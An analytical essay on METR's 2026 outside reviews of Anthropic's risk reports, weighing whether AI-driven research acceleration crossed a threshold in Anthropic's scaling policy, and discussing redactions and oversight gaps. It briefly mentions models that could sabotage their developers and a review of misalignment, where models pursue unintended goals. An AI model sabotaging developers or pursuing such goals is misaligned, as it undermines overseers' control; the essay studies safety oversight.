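In 2026 METR twice tested Anthropic's account of how far AI was automating the company's research. METR had no legal powers and got access by agreement with Anthropic. It examined whether AI had sped up the research enough to cross a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. In May METR worked from Anthropic's report and some extra material. In November it could draw on eleven weeks with the company's internal data, and it came closer to saying that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it could publish only a minority of its best evidence.

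### The threshold and what crossing it requires

If AI systems speed up AI research enough, models that can help make weapons or sabotage their developers could arrive before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic gives this as a reason for the threshold.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out two ways to cross the threshold. One is full replacement, meaning the models could do the work of all Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other, which METR and Anthropic came to disagree about, is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress" in AI's overall capabilities. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause, so that the trend, if it continued, would probably speed up further.

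Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together make a ninefold gain. Gains multiply from year to year, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

The normal rate also has to be demanding. Anthropic compares current progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling researchers' productivity does not count as doubling the rate of progress, because a researcher who writes code twice as fast may wait just as long for a training run. Anthropic clarified this in April after readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either.

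Once its models cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security research projects and to log all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for threats. It also plans to check its models' behaviour systematically and to have internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do. It would report on all this, subject to review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" outside party.

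Anthropic recommends much more for the industry as a whole. It says developers at this level should make a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not cause catastrophe by stealing a model, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so by misusing one. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone. It can still pause development but no longer promises to do so on its own. It had also started some of the planned work early, launching the security projects by April. So a finding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold would matter, but it would force fewer changes than the word "threshold" suggests.

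Anthropic also makes the finding itself. The policy treats the threshold as met "if we determine" that one of the two conditions holds.

### May: a weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR replied in May: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

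Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey in which Anthropic had asked staff how they used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's own earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

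METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are stronger evidence than the lack of reports, since a company might not announce that its model had automated something.

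Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR published a second version of its review that took the expected changes into account. This version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, repeated METR's main objection that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR told readers to use the original review, which covered the text Anthropic had first sent, and promised another update if the final public text differed in important ways.

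Publishing both versions was sensible. If METR had published only a review of the corrected report, outsiders would not have known what METR had caught. But "METR agrees that the risk is very low" and "METR finds the argument inadequate" were now both true, and anyone could quote whichever suited them.

### August: "not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next report, the August *Risk Report* (2026), described the company as of 15 July. The most capable models it covered were Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. It lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since February, so METR's two reviews used slightly different standards.

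According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products. Anthropic also said AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not think AI had doubled its speed.

Anthropic also wrote a private version, which METR read. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

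Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR apparently suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The 1.97 figure is second-hand and comes from only one indicator, so it should not carry much weight. But ETV Bharat quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which supports the general point.

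The public sentence was not false, since Anthropic's best private estimate was below two, but it left out how uncertain that estimate was. To illustrate with invented error sizes, suppose the estimate is 1.97 and the true value typically differs from it by about 0.3 in either direction. The chance that the true value exceeds two is then about 46%. Anthropic thought the estimate was probably too high, but even if it is lowered to 1.8, the chance is about 25%. A reader told "not yet" would probably have guessed a much lower figure.

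On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". "Early warning" seems a fair name for the acceleration test, since research would presumably speed up before AI could replace the researchers.

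The two judgements are compatible. The purpose of a warning is to prompt action early, and it can come before any harm is done, so the absence of harm so far is not a reason to ignore it.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR could say this because it had also been measuring the acceleration for itself. It worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data.

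Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes METR's summary of what it saw. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training and measures of how efficient its algorithms had become. METR also saw headcount, figures on how much code staff wrote, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about 15 interviews with important staff. These covered a wide range of subjects agreed in advance, but not the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration met METR often and spent a lot of time collecting data for it.

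In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive. Brinsa adds that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. So METR relied on Anthropic's test scores for the newest models, which mattered most to its result.

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Most of the METR staff on the project had concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate. Some of their colleagues disagreed. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates.

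### How far to trust the 1.9

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score for each model. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa explains that METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as the others by using the day when most Anthropic employees could start using them.

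The interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test tasks was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean that hardly anything had changed, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic reported 1.7 on this kind of measure in the system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae explains that METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

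METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply increased its training compute faster than before, but it was much less sure what had caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while others said they were trying many more ideas because an experiment no longer took a day or two to set up.

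The most striking number comes from informal Slack polls and is the least useful. In October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which The Indian Express notes was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, though a reviewer looking for alarming results might have given them more weight. METR deserves credit for consistency, since it had also dismissed the May staff survey, which pointed towards low risk.

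METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look larger. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved in real use.

### Whether a doubling would cross the line

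According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's official position on the July models was only that this was plausible. Both views depend on how one interprets the baseline.

Suppose Anthropic's rate of progress has exactly doubled, and that AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR guessed. Without AI, the company would still have the other 20% of the increase, so it would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. The current rate is only about 1.7 times that. On this reading of the policy, Anthropic would cross the line at about 2.4 times its old rate, assuming the other causes stayed the same. METR's rough range of 1.3 to 3 includes values on both sides of that line.

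The policy's wording also supports Cotra's view, because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has already observed. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would halt progress within twelve months, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times. If the pace is still rising, a company close to the threshold should probably expect to cross it.

The public evidence is too uncertain to establish that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it is strong enough that Anthropic should now have to argue that it had not.

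### The redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

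Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, answered the same day in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speedup were "commercially sensitive" and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still considering the question.

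His argument is strongest for specific methods. If one change in training explains much of the acceleration, publishing it could speed up every competitor. The argument is weaker for some other evidence METR saw. A range for AI's share of the speedup, or a count of how many of the 15 interviewees thought AI was the main cause, would probably help a competitor very little. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material was of this kind, but a neutral reader with access to the full report could.

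Publishing the hidden evidence would not by itself have settled what it meant. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. More openness would have let other experts try, but they might have disagreed just as much.

McCandlish did not say whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He left that to the analysis Anthropic had promised, in which it would also announce new steps on safety and security. Anthropic had set no public deadline for the answer, and METR had no way to impose one.

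### October: a veto and no redactions

METR's October review of the same August report went very differently. It covered the chapter on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers never intended. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the whole review and redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's comments but changed no conclusions.

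Anthropic removed most of the best evidence in November but nothing in October, when it had more formal control. The November reviewers had seen much more that they could reveal, which probably explains the difference. Jurkovic and colleagues called their October review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced its new terms for outside reviewers, and expected different terms in future.

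A count of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness. If companies were judged by it, the easiest way to score well would be to show reviewers less. The veto still mattered in October even though Anthropic did not use it, because the reviewers knew while writing that the company could stop publication. They reported no effect on their conclusions, and there is no sign of one, but a reader can't tell whether the veto led them to leave anything out.

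### Scoring the case

The table scores the November work on the questions that any review of a safety plan has to settle.

| Question | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order it? | Anthropic invited METR. Since 29 April the company's trust has also had the right to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers | Fair. A second body could ask, but both belong to Anthropic's own structure |
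| Who could end it? | METR depended on Anthropic's consent for access. The work ran for its full eleven weeks | Weak on paper, good in practice |
| What did the reviewers see? | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few things, and METR did not test the unreleased models | Strong |
| What could they show? | Their main conclusions, one detailed benchmark analysis and a list of what was missing | Weak on evidence, good on conclusions |
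| When did it come? | 113 days after the date the risk report described, but with data up to October | Late for the July models, timely for the newer ones |
| What had to follow? | Nothing that METR could enforce. Anthropic promised its own report | Weak |

The low score for required follow-up is the most serious, and more access would not raise it. METR found that a public safety document understated something important and said so while the subject still mattered, as one would hope an outside reviewer would. But its finding did not oblige Anthropic to decide anything. Anthropic could decide for itself whether the threshold had been crossed, when to answer and what to do, and it may have decided well.

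The policy also lets Anthropic decide when its models cross this threshold, and review by an outside expert is one of the measures it plans for models that do. A company that wanted to avoid outside review could keep finding that its models fell just short. Anthropic invited METR in anyway, which is good evidence that it was not using the rule this way. A commissioner drafting a similar policy should still require outside review to start well before the threshold, perhaps at an estimated acceleration of 1.5.

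Some of the review's effects may come through other people. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thought legislators should want the full METR report. A subpoena could get the redacted evidence to people with the power to act on it without giving it to competitors, if Congress kept it secret.

### What an outsider can conclude

Someone with no access to Anthropic can be fairly confident that its models improved faster on benchmarks after October 2025. METR and McCandlish both think so, and Anthropic had already published a figure of 1.7. It's also reasonable to believe that AI was a substantial cause, although the 80% is a guess and nobody outside the company can check it.

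METR's change of mind is some further evidence. It had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on computing power. Mowshowitz says Ryan Greenblatt, the outside researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face inquiry, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When reviewers change their minds after seeing secret data, the data probably contained something persuasive. But this only helps readers who already trust METR's judgement, and METR itself thought readers were having to rely on that judgement too much.

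The estimate is for well-specified tasks, and METR was less certain about work with vague goals, such as deciding which experiment to try next. An outsider therefore can't conclude that Anthropic's research as a whole goes twice as fast. The results also don't show that other developers have sped up by the same amount.

METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low applies to the models that existed on 15 July. It does not cover Models 3 and 4, which finished training later and contributed to the October estimate. A company or journalist would be wrong to cite METR as having found Anthropic's current models safe.

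Anyone reading Anthropic's promised report should check which models it covers, what it uses as the normal rate of progress, and whether it gives a range as well as a central estimate. If the private range again includes two, Anthropic should say so in the public version.
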